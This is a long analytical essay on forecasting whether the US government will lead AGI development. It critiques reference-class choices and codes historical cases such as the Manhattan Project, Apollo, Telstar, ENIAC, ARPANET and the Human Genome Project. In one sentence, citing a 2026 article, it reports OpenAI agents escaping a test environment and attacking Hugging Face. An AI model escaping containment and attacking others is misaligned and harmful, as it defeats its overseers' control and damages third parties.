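Davidson noted that his own list had the same bias towards fields that had succeeded, and he tried to correct for it with a more conservative estimate. His optimistic estimate gave a 50% chance of AGI within 50 years of effort, while the conservative one gave 25% within 100 years. In his model, the first implies a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 and the second about 4%. He had to choose the size of the correction by judgement, because a list of successes doesn't show how many failures are missing.

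Fame is a second source of bias. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May argued in *Thinking in Time* (1986) that decision-makers tend to seize on a past event that comes easily to mind and don't ask how it differs from the present. In the swine flu scare of 1976, one of their examples, officials thought of the 1918 pandemic and the government vaccinated some 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong found that American leaders relied heavily on the Korean War when they chose to escalate in Vietnam in 1965, partly because it was recent and similar on the surface. He also found that they tended to keep an analogy even when others pointed out its flaws.

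Choosing famous technologies raises the same problem, because the dramatic ones are often government projects. Far more people can name the Manhattan Project than the company that first mass-produced transistors. Researchers sometimes choose cases by prominence deliberately. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He says he chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, and also because they differ from one another. This suits his purpose of testing the comparisons that policymakers hear. But calculating a base rate from his four cases would make no sense, because the rate would depend on which comparisons were fashionable in 2024.

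### Borrowed lists

Using somebody else's list guards against choosing cases because they are famous or because they support the answer one hopes for. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar weren't trying to show that governments lead technology, so their choices are unlikely to favour either governments or companies. But a list made for another purpose may not suit this one. The 2024 forum study gives one entry each to nanotechnology, which is a whole field, and to a method of extending a virus's host range through protein design, which is a single line of research. It also includes the Standard Model of physics but not relativity or quantum mechanics, and it leaves out CRISPR and the F-35 fighter.

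Entries of such different sizes are hard to count. A specific machine such as ENIAC has a team, a sponsor and a completion date, so a researcher can find out who decided what. Biotechnology has thousands of developers, and the answer depends on which of them the researcher treats as the inventor. Vermeer similarly describes his four technologies as groups of devices, systems and technical knowledge. Some entries, such as the periodic table and the structure of DNA, are discoveries rather than technologies, and a government can't "acquire" a discovery that anyone can read about in a journal.

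The restriction to American cases is easier to defend, because the forecast is about the US government, whose budget, laws and habits differ from those of other states. But it removes most of the evidence. The general-purpose class shrinks from about two dozen technologies to five, and the losses include electricity and the railway, which people who expect private AI development like to cite. The restriction also excludes international projects. The Human Genome Project is dropped from the dual-use class because other countries took part, even though American agencies were among its leaders. This may remove publicly funded science more often than private inventions, since governments often share the cost of large research projects with allies.

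The last problem is that forecasters can almost always find a reference class that gives the result they want, as *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, a post on a rationality forum, points out. Cheng worries about this in court, where each side has a reason to look for such a class. In the AI forecast, two people could cite very different figures without making anything up. Someone who expects a government project can class AGI as a megaproject and cite 78%, while an opponent can class it with other AI and cite 23%.

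This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Eight of the eleven workshop participants raised their forecasts because of the historical data. In their comments, they mentioned megaprojects three times, dual-use technologies twice and ambitious goals once, and these are the three classes with the highest percentages. That is partly to be expected, since people explaining why they raised a forecast will mention the numbers that led them to raise it. Still, nobody gave either of the two lower classes as a reason for leaving a forecast unchanged, even though the historical record of AI itself seems at least as relevant as the cost of infrastructure.

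### Inventions and takeovers

None of the IAPS cases is a nationalisation, and one participant gave this as a reason to think that the government won't nationalise an AI company. The inference is weak because a list of inventions would leave out most government takeovers. The US government has taken over private businesses many times, but mostly ones that used established technology.

The US government took control of the railroads at the end of 1917 and returned them in 1920. It ran the telephone and telegraph companies for a year from August 1918. During the Second World War it seized factories and coal mines, often to end strikes. President Truman tried to seize the steel mills in 1952, but the Supreme Court stopped him. Later cases usually followed a failure. In 1976 the government combined several bankrupt railroads into a new company, Conrail. After the September 11 attacks it replaced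 most private airport screeners with federal employees, and in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 it took majority stakes in the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors.

These cases are useful for forecasting whether Washington will take over OpenAI or Anthropic, because they show what tends to set off a takeover, how long it lasts, and whether the courts allow it. They can't show who will develop a new technology first, because in every case the developers had finished their work long before the takeover. This limitation matters for the IAPS forecast in particular, since a seizure after the company has built AIR-10 doesn't count as government-led. It matters less for the Metaculus question about whether the government will take control of any American AI company before 2029, which has no such condition.

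A list of takeovers doesn't give a base rate, because it leaves out the cases where no takeover happened. To get a rate, the forecaster also has to count the industries that the government could have taken over and didn't. Suppose there were 20 important industries and 10 takeovers over 100 years. That is 10 takeovers in 2,000 industry-years, or 0.5% per industry per year and about 5% over a decade. If all 10 takeovers fell in 20 years of war or economic crisis, the rate in those years was 10/400, or 2.5%, and the chance over a decade of constant crisis would be about 22%. Real takeovers do cluster in wars and crises, so a forecaster who used this reference class would mostly be forecasting whether there will be a crisis.

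AI policy researchers already treat these as separate questions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, lists about 400 open questions. One is how a centralised American project could bring in existing AI projects at home and abroad. Another is how private companies usually develop national-security technology. Answering the first calls for studying past takeovers and mergers, while answering the second calls for studying defence contracts. The IAPS classes would help little with the first.

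### The railroad and the space programme

One early attempt to use technological history more carefully relied on a single comparison. In 1965 the historian Bruce Mazlish edited *The Railroad and the Space Program: An Exploration in Historical Analogy*, the product of an American Academy of Arts and Sciences project with NASA funding. Its contributors used nineteenth-century railroads to explore how the space programme might affect American society.

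Different specialists examined different parts of the comparison between rockets and railroads, including technology, business organisation, the economy, and the effect on the American imagination. One of them was the economic historian Robert Fogel, who had recently argued that the American economy of 1890 would have been only slightly smaller without railroads. If he was right, people who promised that space travel would transform the economy "as the railroads did" were overstating what the railroads had done. A forecaster who counts cases can make a similar mistake by relying on the popular account of who built each technology.

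Splitting up the comparison also shows why an analogy that is good for one purpose can be bad for another. Private companies built most American railroads, though with generous public aid, including large land grants. NASA ran the Moon programme and hired contractors to do much of the work. The two may have had similar effects on society, but using the railroads to predict who would lead space exploration would have given the wrong answer. In Franklin's terms, a feature is relevant to a particular outcome, so a class that is good for predicting a technology's effects needs a separate justification before anyone uses it to predict who will develop the technology.

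### Fixing the rule first

The best protection against most of these faults is to decide which cases to include before looking at who led them. A forecaster can do this in five steps:

1. Write down the outcome and the country. "Which organisation completes the first working version in the United States?" needs different cases from "Will the government own the leading company?"
2. For each feature, write down why it should affect who leads, and in which direction. If there is no expected direction, as with dual-use technologies, the class deserves less weight.
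3. Choose a list that somebody compiled for reasons unrelated to government leadership.
4. Set the filters for country, date, size and importance, then apply them to the whole list and publish the exclusions with reasons.
5. Only then code who led each project.

Suppose the rule is to count only "technologies first demonstrated in the United States after 1900 by an identifiable team". The airplane qualifies, but biotechnology doesn't because no single team demonstrated it. Biotechnology stays out even if the forecaster later finds that including it would have helped the argument.

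No forecaster can follow this procedure perfectly, because they already know who built technologies like the atomic bomb and so have some idea of what a rule will produce. Having a second person apply the filters helps, and publishing the rule at least lets critics see where the forecaster made an exception. Anderson-Samways and Delaney already do much of this. They name their source lists, give their filters, and record the cases they excluded as foreign.

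When classes conflict, there is no procedure for choosing between them, so the forecaster should report several. Davidson did this for the timing of AGI with four classes: ambitious technologies, technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020, developments that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He had the best data for the conjectures, which mathematicians had resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. But he considered them the least informative, because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. He gave the most weight to ambitious technologies, although his data for them was worse, and he didn't find a formula useful for combining the four. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* points out that his framework depends heavily on this subjective selection. But because he published each class separately, readers who disagree with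 his weights can substitute their own.

A forecast about who will build AIR-10 can be reported in the same way. The forecaster would give all five percentages, from 23% to 78%, with the number of cases behind each, and then say which classes deserve the most weight and why. If one reader thinks cost will decide the matter and another thinks the existing AI companies have too large a lead, both can then see how much their disagreement changes the forecast.

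## Coding the atomic bomb and the space programme

People who expect governments to lead usually cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Both pass almost any test of government leadership, because the government decided that the work would happen, paid for it and took the result. Both still need careful coding, because companies and universities did most of the work. To judge whether the same reasons apply to a new technology, a forecaster also has to know why the state led.

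### Who ran the Manhattan Project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a uranium bomb. Roosevelt began the American bomb effort by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under the director of the National Bureau of Standards. In June 1940 the committee became part of the National Defense Research Committee. At this stage the government acted much like a research council, with the engineer Vannevar Bush placing military research contracts with universities and companies through the new body.

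The decision to go further took two years. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme on 9 October 1941, according to *Are you really in a race?*, a short history drawn mainly from books by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg. He limited policy decisions to a few officials and science advisers. In June 1942 he had the Army take over construction of the plants, and in September the Army put General Leslie Groves in charge. By the following spring Groves's organisation had the research contracts too. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* dates the project's real start to his appointment, a little less than three years before the successful test of July 1945.

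The code therefore depends on when the project began. A forecaster looking at the uranium work in 1940 would have seen academic research with small federal grants, which fails the IAPS test, but by the end of 1942 would have seen a military programme.

About 129,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak in June 1944. Fewer than 2,000 of them were military personnel, and contractors employed most of the rest. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, in return for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran one uranium enrichment plant and Union Carbide ran another. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, New Mexico, where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs. The government owned the plants, the uranium and plutonium, and the finished weapons.

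Neither the contractors nor the scientists had any say over what happened to the weapons. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, a critique by Martin and Halina from about 2019, describes the Franck Report, in which a group of Chicago physicists predicted an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb militarily. The government used it anyway. The project meets both IAPS criteria because officials decided whether the work continued and how to use its product.

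The two American studies agree on that but describe the organisation differently. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney call the Manhattan Project a consortium because it coordinated several laboratories. They count a laboratory as a government lab if an agency owns most of it or officials dominate its management, so Los Alamos qualifies even though a university ran it. A coder who regarded the whole Manhattan Project as a single laboratory would have to classify the bomb as a government lab project instead.

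The 2024 forum study counted the atomic bomb project's staff as government employees because they were primarily working for the government, but it counted the builders of ENIAC as academics. Both Los Alamos and ENIAC had a university contract with the military, so the contract can't explain the difference. Working conditions might explain it, since the Los Alamos staff lived in a closed town under Army security while the ENIAC team stayed on campus.

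This choice doesn't affect the forum study's base rate, but it affects the share of government-controlled technologies that contractors completed. If the bomb counts as one whole case and a second coder classifies it by who paid the wages, the contractors' share rises from 1.7/7.7 (22%) to 2.7/7.7 (about 35%). One judgement about one case therefore adds about 13 percentage points to any estimate, based on these figures, of the chance that a future government project would run through a company.

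### Apollo and its contractors

NASA was less than three years old in May 1961, when President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing. But it had inherited thousands of staff from an older federal aeronautics agency and had taken over the Army rocket team led by Wernher von Braun. The government therefore began Apollo with expertise of its own, which it had mostly lacked when it began work on the bomb.

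Companies still built nearly everything that flew. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the Saturn V rocket. North American also built the command module, and Grumman built the lunar lander. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory designed the guidance computer. In the mid-1960s NASA had about 35,000 employees, while its contractors had more than 300,000 people working on its programmes.

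NASA made the important decisions itself. Its managers chose the route to the Moon, set the specifications, and accepted or rejected what the factories delivered. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for about twenty months and had North American redesign the capsule. In 1970 it cancelled the last three planned landings, although companies had already built much of the hardware. NASA also owned the spacecraft and decided who flew them. Apollo therefore passes both parts of the IAPS test. It fits the consortium category best because several NASA centres and many companies took part.

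It is harder to say who completed it. Grumman employees built the lander on the company's premises, but NASA directed the launch and its astronauts landed the craft. A coder following the forum author's method could reasonably split the case between government and private company.

Advocates of a national AI programme sometimes prefer Apollo to the bomb as a model. The two projects took similar shares of the economy, but *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) contrasts a secret military effort to build one weapon with a public, civilian programme whose technologies had many uses. This distinction matters for the follow-up question of which part of government would be in charge. A simple average of the IAPS reference classes puts military or intelligence control of government-led projects at 77%. The workshop participants, who did not see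 that figure, gave 46% for AIR-10. Apollo supports their lower number, though NASA was created partly in response to a military rival.

Chessen and Martell's proposal might not count as government-led. They want federal money for AI education, data, energy, safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect, and the government could fund all of this without meeting either IAPS criterion. Apollo itself passes the test, but an "Apollo programme for AI" could fail it, so a forecaster has to judge a proposal by its contents rather than its name. The same applies to Energy Secretary Chris Wright's statement, which Fortune (2025) reported, that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project". He was describing a race in which private companies train the leading models.

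### Changing the unit

"The space race" is a loose label for many projects, and different organisations led them.

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961. Sergei Korolev's design bureau, which did most of the work, belonged to the state, so the programme is clearly coded as government-led. This code is of little use for forecasting, because the state also owned every other enterprise that could have attempted the work. Adding Soviet cases to a reference class would raise the share of government-led cases without showing when a government leads instead of companies that could do the work themselves.

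In the United States, a private company could develop space technology, as AT&T did with the Telstar communications satellite. AT&T, which dominated American long-distance telephony, paid for Telstar, and its Bell Laboratories designed and built it. NASA launched the satellite for a fee in July 1962, and it relayed live television across the Atlantic. AT&T depended on the state for the launch, which NASA could have refused, but it decided for itself to develop the satellite and kept control of it.

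Congress then worried that AT&T would extend its monopoly into space. Some senators wanted public ownership and filibustered the bill that became the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. The Act created Comsat, a private corporation that sold half its shares to communications companies and half to the public. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Comsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into service in 1965. In this case, the government decided that a private corporation would lead, and then let it do so.

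Four decades later NASA gave up building its own vehicle for supplying the International Space Station. From 2006 it paid SpaceX part of the cost of developing the Falcon 9 rocket and the Dragon capsule, in instalments tied to milestones, and afterwards it bought flights as a service. SpaceX made its first contracted cargo delivery in 2012 and began carrying NASA astronauts in 2020. SpaceX owns the rockets and sells launches to other customers, though NASA was its most important customer in the early years.

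The table applies the IAPS test to these projects. The codes do not come from the IAPS dataset.

| Project | Who decided on development | Who got the result | Government-led? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | NASA, with money from Congress | NASA | Yes |
| Telstar | AT&T | AT&T | No |
| Early Bird | Comsat | Comsat and its international partners | No |
| Falcon 9 and Dragon | SpaceX, with NASA's money and milestones | SpaceX | No |

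If a dataset has one entry for American spaceflight and codes it based on Apollo, the government-led share is 100%. With these four entries, the share is one of four, or 25%. Adding Explorer 1 (the first American satellite, launched by the Army), the Corona spy satellites and the Global Positioning System, all government-led, raises it to four of seven, or 57%. The share depends on which projects are included, even when the definition of leadership stays the same and every project is coded correctly. The forecaster therefore has to decide which projects resemble the one being forecast. For a system that a company could sell to anyone, Telstar and Falcon 9 are good candidates.

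### When the state leads

Explanations of why the state led the atomic bomb and Apollo programmes usually include some combination of five conditions: war or rivalry, a single buyer, secrecy, no commercial market, and expertise within government. Comparing the cases shows that some of these conditions matter more than others.

Both programmes had a rival. American officials believed that Germany had a head start on the bomb, and after 1957 they could see that the Soviet Union was ahead in space. The belief about Germany was enough to motivate the bomb programme. *Are you really in a race?* dates Hitler's decision against an atomic programme to June 1942, the month in which the US Army took over construction, but the Americans did not know about his decision. Rivalry can't fully explain why government developed these technologies, because AT&T, a private company, built Telstar during the same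 Cold War, a year after Kennedy's speech, and launched it on a NASA rocket.

Telstar differed from Apollo in having a commercial market. People would pay to telephone across the ocean, but no private customer would pay a company to put two men on the Moon. The bomb had no private market either, and no government would have allowed one. Having a single buyer is nearly the same condition as lacking a commercial market, but one can occur without the other. For example, the Pentagon is the main buyer of military communications equipment, but the manufacturers may sell similar equipment to civilians.

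Secrecy is less important. It gives a state a reason to run a project itself, but a state can also lead a project that isn't secret. The bomb project was secret from most of Congress, while hundreds of millions of people watched Apollo live on television.

The government also doesn't need its own experts at the start. In 1939 the relevant physicists worked in universities and the chemical engineers in companies, and the Army hired both. Who has the expertise seems to affect the form of a government project more than whether there is one. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite Lockheed Martin's fighter jets as a model for a private contractor project. Fighter development involves rivalry, secrecy and mostly one buyer, so the government directs it, but the engineers who know how to build the jets work for a company.

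The atomic bomb and the space programme are weak precedents for a new case unless officials regard a rivalry as urgent and no private firm is willing and able to build the technology for its own customers. Secrecy and in-house expertise strengthen the analogy but are not required. This judgement rests on a handful of cases, and one clear counterexample would change it.

Martin and Halina give a different list of reasons why the Manhattan Project succeeded: the science was already mature, the task was narrow, war and emigration had gathered the experts in one country, money was almost unlimited, and everyone feared Hitler. The first three mainly explain why the project worked so fast, so they would matter to someone asking whether a government AI project could win. Only money and fear help explain why a government rather than a company would start an AI project.

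When they wrote, no AI project had funding close to the bomb's, and they thought only a wealthy state, probably at war, could supply that much. Private investors have since put more than $1 trillion into the leading AI companies. AI is now closer to the bomb project in scale, but the bomb is a weaker precedent for government development, because DuPont would never have built Hanford with its shareholders' money, while AI companies don't need the Treasury to pay for their data centres.

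### Does AI meet the conditions?

A commentary in Mint from October 2026 calls the bomb and AI "polar opposites" because the government initiated and oversaw the whole atomic enterprise. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether private companies, which lead AI now, will keep leading it. Universities led the uranium work in 1940, before the government took it over.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) gives more specific reasons for doubting the comparison. Nuclear states keep their weapons in military custody and work hard to prevent unauthorised use, whereas AI companies earn money by getting their models to as many users as possible. She adds that a president who can launch nuclear weapons has an electoral mandate and can be impeached, while the executives who release AI models answer to investors.

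Gibbons's point about distribution supports a forecast of private development, since a technology with millions of paying users lacks the condition that most clearly separated Apollo from Telstar. Her point about authority, if it affects the forecast at all, supports government development, because a public that dislikes unelected executives making such decisions may want officials to make them. Gibbons says that if the models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they should have the same protection as nuclear weapons. She doubts that this is possible, citing the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. She asks for oversight and regulation of every developer, which would restrain the companies without making their projects government-led.

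The historian Adam Tooze attributes the difference to political economy. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he writes that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" fuel today's dangerous technologies. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This is a reason to expect private leadership to persist, because a president who halted or seized the leading AI companies would hurt many investors. If the market crashed anyway, the government could step in, as it did at General Motors, but it would probably be rescuing companies that had already developed their models.

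Another objection concerns public opinion. Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian account of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, reports the argument that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to make its dangers undeniable, so politicians will struggle to win support for controls. This may well be right about treaties and laws, but it has little bearing on who develops the technology, since Roosevelt approved the bomb nearly four years before Hiroshima without asking the public.

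The strongest argument for expecting the state to step in is the risk of theft. A comment on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends Aschenbrenner's worry about stolen models to algorithms. Algorithms that make training cheaper also become national security secrets, because a rival who has them needs a smaller computing cluster. Researchers carry those algorithms in their heads, so the government has to control the researchers as well as the computers, which makes the company look a lot like Los Alamos. The commenter thinks electricity, aerospace and the internet had no single hard step like model training to guard, which would explain why the state left so much of them to companies.

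This argument identifies a feature that could make AI more like the bomb than like Telstar, even if AI has a market. But it has two weaknesses. First, government control did not prevent theft at Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. A state may take over development to protect a secret and still fail to protect it, and officials might consider that risk beforehand. Second, a state can require security clearances at an arms company without directing its work. Chessen and Martell doubt that AI secrets could be kept in any case, because knowledge of the current methods has spread worldwide since 2017.

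American politicians plainly believe in the rivalry with China, but so far they have drawn a different conclusion from it than Roosevelt did from the rivalry he faced. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* describes the race as the central justification for the Trump administration's deregulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument partly to the companies. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. No company could have made that argument about the atomic bomb in 1942, because no American company was developing one of its own. So rivalry can be a reason for government to help private developers where strong ones already exist.

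The government might be less willing to leave development to private companies if officials thought those companies were losing a race with a foreign rival. The United States believed it was behind when it committed to building the bomb and again when it committed to reaching the Moon. Five of the eleven IAPS participants thought legal compulsion would be more likely if a military adversary had very advanced capabilities, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney make the same connection for coercive measures generally. A forecaster should therefore pay less attention to speeches about a race than to signs that officials believe the country is losing one, such as classified briefings that alarm senators of both parties.

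Short of that, officials who want more from AI companies have a more recent precedent in SpaceX. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes support for government-backed multiyear contracts with the leading companies. Despite the paper's title, such contracts could put the companies in a position like SpaceX's with NASA, selling the government a system they also sell to others. The contracts alone would not meet the IAPS test.

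AI most clearly fails the condition that there be no commercial market, but a government can remove a market by law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of fissile material in the United States. Congress let companies own reactors from 1954 and the fuel from 1964. A ban on selling the most capable AI models to anyone except the government would have a similar effect and would change the forecast more than further calls for a Manhattan Project.

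## Coding the computer, the internet, the airplane and the human genome

The US government led the atomic bomb project and Apollo from the main engineering work through to use. But for most technologies, one organisation does the science, another builds the first working version, and others produce it in quantity. To code who developed the technology, a coder has to pick a stage. The code often depends on that choice, so two coders who agree on all the facts can still give opposite codes.

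### Several first computers

The US Army needed firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim, and people with desk calculators couldn't produce them fast enough, so in 1943 it signed a contract with the University of Pennsylvania, where J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly designed ENIAC. The machine cost about $750,000 (Mowery 2011, *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*). It first ran in late 1945, after the war had ended. The Army could have cancelled the contract, and it took the finished machine to its proving ground in Maryland. ENIAC therefore meets both IAPS criteria, even though academics did the work.

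ENIAC was the first computer only under a particular description, and it has several rivals:

- In Berlin in 1941, Konrad Zuse finished the Z3, which followed a program punched into film but used telephone relays rather than electronic valves. A German aeronautical research institute paid part of the cost.
- By 1942 John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry at Iowa State College had built an electronic machine that could solve sets of equations and do nothing else. In 1973 an American court struck down the ENIAC patent, partly because it found that Mauchly had taken ideas from Atanasoff.
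- Colossus, the work of Tommy Flowers and his colleagues at the British Post Office, was helping to break German ciphers by early 1944. The Post Office was a government department, so the state employed the engineers as well as owning the machine.
- In June 1948 a team at the University of Manchester ran the first program held in a computer's own electronic memory. ENIAC had needed rewiring for each new problem.

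A coder looking for the first electronic computer of any kind could choose an academic project in Iowa, while one looking for an electronic machine that did important work could choose Colossus, which was built at a British government laboratory. A list restricted to American cases leaves out Colossus, the clearest government project of the five. Britain also kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so anyone compiling a list before then would have missed it.

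The American government stayed involved after ENIAC. Mowery lists 19 government-funded projects that produced electronic computers between 1945 and 1955. One of them was SEAC, which the National Bureau of Standards built in 1950. It was the first fully operational American computer to store its program in memory. Federal money paid for 59% of computer research at seven large companies, including IBM and General Electric, from 1949 to 1959.

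Companies nevertheless led the move to large-scale use. The most successful computer of the 1950s was the IBM 650, which sold 1,800 units. IBM had forecast sales of 250, including 50 to the federal government, and the expected government sales helped persuade it to go ahead. But IBM made the decision, owned the design and sold the machine to whoever wanted it. In Britain, a catering company, J. Lyons, built its own computer and was using it for bakery accounts by 1951. By 1966, the federal government had no more than 10% of the computers installed in the United States.

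The armed forces had helped to bring this about by spreading technical information widely, because they thought they would need a whole industry to develop and use computers. The mathematician John von Neumann's report on ENIAC's successor circulated so freely that Army lawyers decided nobody could patent its basic ideas. A government can lead development of the first version of a technology and then deliberately give up control of later ones.

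### Chips and their first customer

An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working one in 1958. He had no government funding but knew the government was interested, according to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988). The Army, Navy and Air Force were all funding research on smaller electronics at the time, including a $26 million Army programme, but Kilby's device didn't fit any of their programmes. In 1959, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor designed a version that factories could mass-produce.

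The government then became the main customer for integrated circuits. IBM, the chip companies' largest private customer, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II missile. Government purchases accounted for all American sales of integrated circuits in 1962.

It is less clear how long the government dominated the market. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) write in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* that Apollo and Minuteman used over 95% of the chips made in 1965. That is probably too high, and a figure of about 95% fits 1963 better. Slomovic estimates that all federal agencies together bought 72% of the 1965 market by value, while a table in Mowery puts the government's share at 55%. Both put the whole market at $79 million, so they probably differ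 over which sales count as government sales.

Even a 95% government share of purchases would not make the integrated circuit government-led under the IAPS test, because a customer doesn't decide whether a company starts or stops its research. Government demand could still have been decisive for the industry. Mowery compares the prospect of military contracts to a prize, which led Texas Instruments to spend its own money on a product that met military requirements. Noyce, in *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, estimated that $2 million of initial government spending grew into about $100 million of research, much of it paid for by companies. He was a Fairchild executive, so he had some reason to stress what companies had spent, but he also credited the government with starting the process.

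The transistor, which Bell Telephone Laboratories invented in 1947, shows why it can matter who pays for research. Bell's managers feared that the military would classify the invention and stop them from selling it, so they told the armed forces about it only a week before the public announcement. Slomovic says they could do this only because they had paid for the research themselves. The military did not insist on secrecy, but if it had, a private invention might have come under government control before anyone used it commercially.

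### ARPANET and its contractor

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department, began planning a network in 1966 so that researchers in different cities could share expensive computers. The main technical idea was packet switching, which cuts a message into small blocks that travel separately. Paul Baran, working at RAND for the Air Force, and Donald Davies, at a British government laboratory, had developed it independently.

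ARPA hired Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a Massachusetts company, to build the computers that would pass the blocks along. The first message went from Los Angeles to Stanford in October 1969. BBN did the engineering and ran the network in its early years, but ARPANET passes the IAPS test because ARPA chose the contractor, set the requirements, and decided who could connect. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives ARPANET as an example of a consortium, since many laboratories took part. A coder who counted only BBN's work could call it a private contractor project.

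ARPANET was a single network that preceded the internet, which is a network of networks. Separate networks needed common rules for exchanging data, and Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed a set with ARPA's support. ARPANET switched to these rules on 1 January 1983. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, later funded a national backbone and shut it down in 1995, when commercial carriers took over the traffic. The code is therefore "government-led" for 1969 and 1983, but "private" if the coder looks at the internet most people have used.

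*History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, an opinion piece in The Hill by an anti-tax campaigner, argues that government control delayed the internet by as much as 17 years. That period runs from 1966, when work on ARPANET began, to 1983, when the network switched to common rules. It includes the time it took to invent the network, and the rules that ended the supposed delay also came from an ARPA project. The piece's stronger argument is that ARPANET's restricted membership drove excluded researchers to build their own networks. But that is a criticism of how the government led, and a slow or closed project can still be government-led.

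### From Kitty Hawk to the wartime factories

There is little room to dispute who built the first working airplane. The Wright brothers paid for their own experiments, built their own wind tunnel, and flew in December 1903. The Hill puts their spending at $2,000, which is probably too high. Samuel Langley's failed machine had cost the War Department $50,000.

The Army turned down the Wrights' offers in 1905, signed a contract with them in 1908 and took delivery of an airplane in 1909. By then the brothers had been flying for more than five years on their own initiative, so the Army's decision to buy an airplane did not determine whether one would be developed.

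Governments began directing airplane production during the world wars. American factories built about 300,000 military airplanes between 1940 and 1945. The government paid for many of the factories, decided which models they would make, and took nearly everything they produced. Before the war, Douglas had developed the DC-3 airliner for American Airlines, a private customer, although airlines then also depended on federal mail contracts. A coder may therefore have to choose a year as well as a stage, because the code for large-scale use is "private" in 1936 but "government-led" in 1943.

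### Two routes to one genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. The US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy planned for it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. Laboratories in Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China joined them. Britain's Sanger Centre produced about a third of the sequence, the largest foreign share, and got most of its money from a charity, the Wellcome Trust.

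In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of laboratory instruments founded Celera Genomics, which said it would sequence the human genome in three years. Celera broke the whole genome into fragments, read them, and had computers put them in order, whereas the public project first mapped the genome and then worked through it piece by piece. Celera also used the public project's data, which the public laboratories posted online within a day or so. It shared its own data less freely because it planned to sell access.

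The public Human Genome Project and the company Celera announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. Scientists still argue about how far Celera's draft depended on the public one. The public project published an essentially complete sequence in 2003. A coder would record a tie between a company and an international consortium if the first draft counts as completion, but a publicly led project if only the 2003 sequence does. Companies have since led in making the DNA sequencing machines that hospitals and laboratories use.

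### The codes by stage

The table gives the main actor at each stage, and the last column describes peacetime use. These codes do not come from either study's dataset.

| Case | Science | First working version | Large-scale use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Universities and individual inventors, some with state money | Army contract with a university (government-led, if ENIAC is the first) | Companies, with heavy federal funding early on |
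| Integrated circuit | Company laboratories, building on wartime public research | Texas Instruments and Fairchild (private) | Companies, with the government as first customer |
| Internet | RAND for the Air Force, and a British government laboratory | ARPA, with BBN as contractor (government-led) | Commercial carriers |
| Airplane | Private experimenters | The Wright brothers (private) | Companies, with government mail contracts and military orders |
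| Human genome | Universities, mostly with public money | Public consortium and Celera (shared) | Companies making machines for public and private laboratories |

Government leadership is most common in the middle column. A coder who always chose peacetime use would classify no case in the table as government-led, while one who counted public money at any stage would classify almost all of them that way.

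A reader of the 2024 forum study objected to two of its codes. The study gave the airplane a zero for US government control, and the reader replied that Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman had all worked for the government in the Second World War. It also gave the genome a zero, although American agencies had started and directed the public project and paid for much of it. The author answered that the codes were imperfect but should be a reasonable approximation on average. For the airplane, Anderson-Samways had looked at who invented it, and the Wright brothers did not work for the government.

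The reader then applied the inventor rule to AI. Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt devised neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI, and the reader said the government had little to do with it. AI would therefore count as private whatever happened next, so the rule can't be the right way to decide who controls it. The author replied that nobody knows which step towards AGI will be crucial. It could be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale, or a new combination of existing methods, so a set of cases coded at different stages might not be a bad guide.

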